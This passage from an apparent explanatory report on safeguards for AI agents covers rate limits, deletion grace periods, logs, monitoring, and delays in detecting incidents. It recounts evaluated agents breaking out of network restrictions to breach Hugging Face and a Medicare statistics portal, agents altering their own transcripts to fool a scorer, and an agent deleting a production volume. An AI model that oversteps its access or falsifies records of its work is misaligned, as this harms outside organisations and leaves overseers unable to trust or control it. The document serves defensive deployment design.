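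Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another support thread, a customer asked for help after losing a volume earlier in April. An employee replied that the interface deleted volumes permanently and pointed to the documentation, which said so. After the PocketOS incident, the company gave both routes the same delay. By enforcing complete mediation downstream, OWASP means putting the rule in the system that carries out the deletion rather than in one of the screens that lead to it.

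The agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet even though OpenAI had designed their environment to prevent it. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be considered fully reliable and that each security goal needs several independent ones. If two independent checks each miss one attempt in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. The gain disappears if the checks depend on the same service, because one fault can then disable both.

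OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections to approved destinations and added controls meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundaries. It has also begun to add tripwires and decoys that no legitimate task would touch, along with software that regularly tests whether the controls still work. These measures make an unknown route less likely and easier to spot, but they cannot guarantee that none remains.

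Logs need the same protection as limits. METR found that agents had altered roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings are compatible if the graders and monitors use a separate record. An investigator should therefore rely on records made outside the agent's environment, such as the logs of the gateway or the affected system.

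### Discovery after the harm

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent ran on an unreleased model, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the access occurred during an evaluation of that model.

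The incident and the Hugging Face case show that detection can take a long time, even at a company that builds the agents. Dates for the Medicare case come partly from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700, under test | One, under test |
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
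| OpenAI noticed | 19 July, and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The affected organisation noticed | In the week of 13 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI about its own role | Late September, from the Australian government |

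OpenAI dates the start of the relevant events to 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet. The alert that led to the discovery came eleven days later, after the attack was over. According to METR, activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face had found the intrusion through its own monitoring several days before OpenAI did.

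Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders investigated an outage that the agents had caused, took the affected service offline and revoked credentials. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

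An organisation that runs thousands of agents needs to know where they all are before it can stop them. OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after the alert of 19 July and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. It then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 55 days to record the access internally and another 29 to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a public address for security tips at 2.42 am. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took the portal offline on 15 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said it was better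 to inform people early with partial information.

The harm appears to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI describes the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and says its review found no evidence that patient records were accessed. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had kept its access. The long delay therefore did not increase the damage, as it would have if the agent had been issuing refunds throughout. But it left the portal's weakness open to others for 89 days and kept the agency from checking for itself.

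Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. It also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Each organisation could see at most its own incidents, which may have looked trivial, and only OpenAI had the records to add them up.

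Reading such records is expensive. The week before Kwon spoke at the inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A log that nobody reads until months later helps with notification and repairs but cannot limit the damage. To limit damage, a deployer has to examine actions while the agent is running and give someone the authority to stop it on incomplete evidence.

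### When slowing the damage is enough

None of this makes rate limits useless. Their defenders claim only that a limit gives people time, and the claim holds when someone is watching and can stop the agent. Suppose an organisation can tolerate K harmful actions. With a token bucket of capacity b that refills at rate r, staff have to stop the agent within:

t = (K − b) / r

If the organisation can tolerate 40 misdirected messages, and the limit allows a burst of ten (b) and then ten an hour (r), staff have three hours to stop the agent. Without a limit, an agent that sends one message a second reaches 40 in 40 seconds, probably before anyone has read an alert.

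OpenAI's new targets show how long a response might take. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious kind of alert, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, an agent could perform at most 20 actions under the limit above, compared with 3,600 at one action a second without a limit. Neither count includes actions taken before the monitoring raised the flag. A deployer who can't afford night staff can lower the rate overnight so that the same number of actions takes until morning.

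OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which the monitoring covers. But the company made its own estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Also, the people who received an alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue. The new rule requires staff to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem, which addresses that failure more directly than a more sensitive alarm would.

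Railway's 48-hour wait is a similar control. It doesn't prevent deletions, and an agent can still request one in seconds. But if a company notices within ten minutes, as PocketOS did, the wait limits the damage to an interruption.

### Harm caused by the limits

Limits can also cause damage when they stop work halfway. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new system by copying each account and then deleting the original. If its budget runs out after 6,000, staff have to work with two incomplete systems, and the account in progress may exist in both. The developer can reduce the risk by having the agent finish each account before starting the next, and by checking beforehand that the remaining budget covers a whole account. The host should also record which accounts are complete so that a later run can resume. An emergency stop has to take effect immediately, even partway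 through an account, so some cleanup will still be needed.

Grace periods can also stop customers from deploying services. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer on the free plan reports being unable to reinstall a service after deleting it. The old volume still counted towards the customer's storage allowance during its 48-hour grace period. Excluding such volumes from the allowance would solve this, though customers could then use deletion to get extra storage for two days at a time.

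A limit can also leave an agent with no acceptable way to finish. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and some of these may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents rarely gave up, and those that did more reasoning in a run were more likely to join these discussions. A smaller budget might therefore have kept some agents out of them, but the figures do not prove this because the hardest tasks also take the most reasoning. Developers should let an agent report that it could not do a task, and should not score that report as worse than a forbidden solution.

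Attackers can block a service by using up its shared quota. Suppose a shop's agent handles ten refund requests an hour in the order they arrive, and eight genuine requests arrive in a typical hour. If an attacker adds 72 false ones at random moments, the agent handles 10 of 80, and on average only one genuine customer gets through. The attack takes little more than one request a minute. With a limit of 100 an hour, the attacker would need 792 false requests for the same effect. A tighter limit therefore lowers the most that a manipulated agent can pay out, but it also makes the service easier to block.

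The shop could give each customer a separate allowance or reserve half the capacity for people with a recent order, so the attacker would need many convincing accounts. If requests above the limit go to a person, a flood of false requests fills that person's queue instead and adds to approval fatigue.

In early July, sustained activity by agents accidentally exhausted a shared internal service at OpenAI and made it unavailable. The outage led responders to discover the intruding agents' accounts. A rate limit that kept the service running could have delayed this discovery, unless the refused requests had triggered an alert.

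Restrictions can also hamper incident responders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but did not present this as an argument against safeguards. METR's investigators needed unusually high rate limits from OpenAI to get through the transcripts in time, and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of model access. A deployer should decide before an incident who may lift which limits for an investigation, and ensure that the agents cannot obtain that permission.

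The least visible drawback of these limits is misplaced confidence. A team that has set a rate limit may check the logs less often, or give an agent a broader credential than it otherwise would. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A team can only find out whether a safeguard works by testing it before it is needed. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer tried to recover an accidentally deleted volume during the grace period. The command to reattach the volume reported success, but the volume stayed marked for deletion and the customer could not open the files. The volume held only development data, and the customer asked what to do differently next time.
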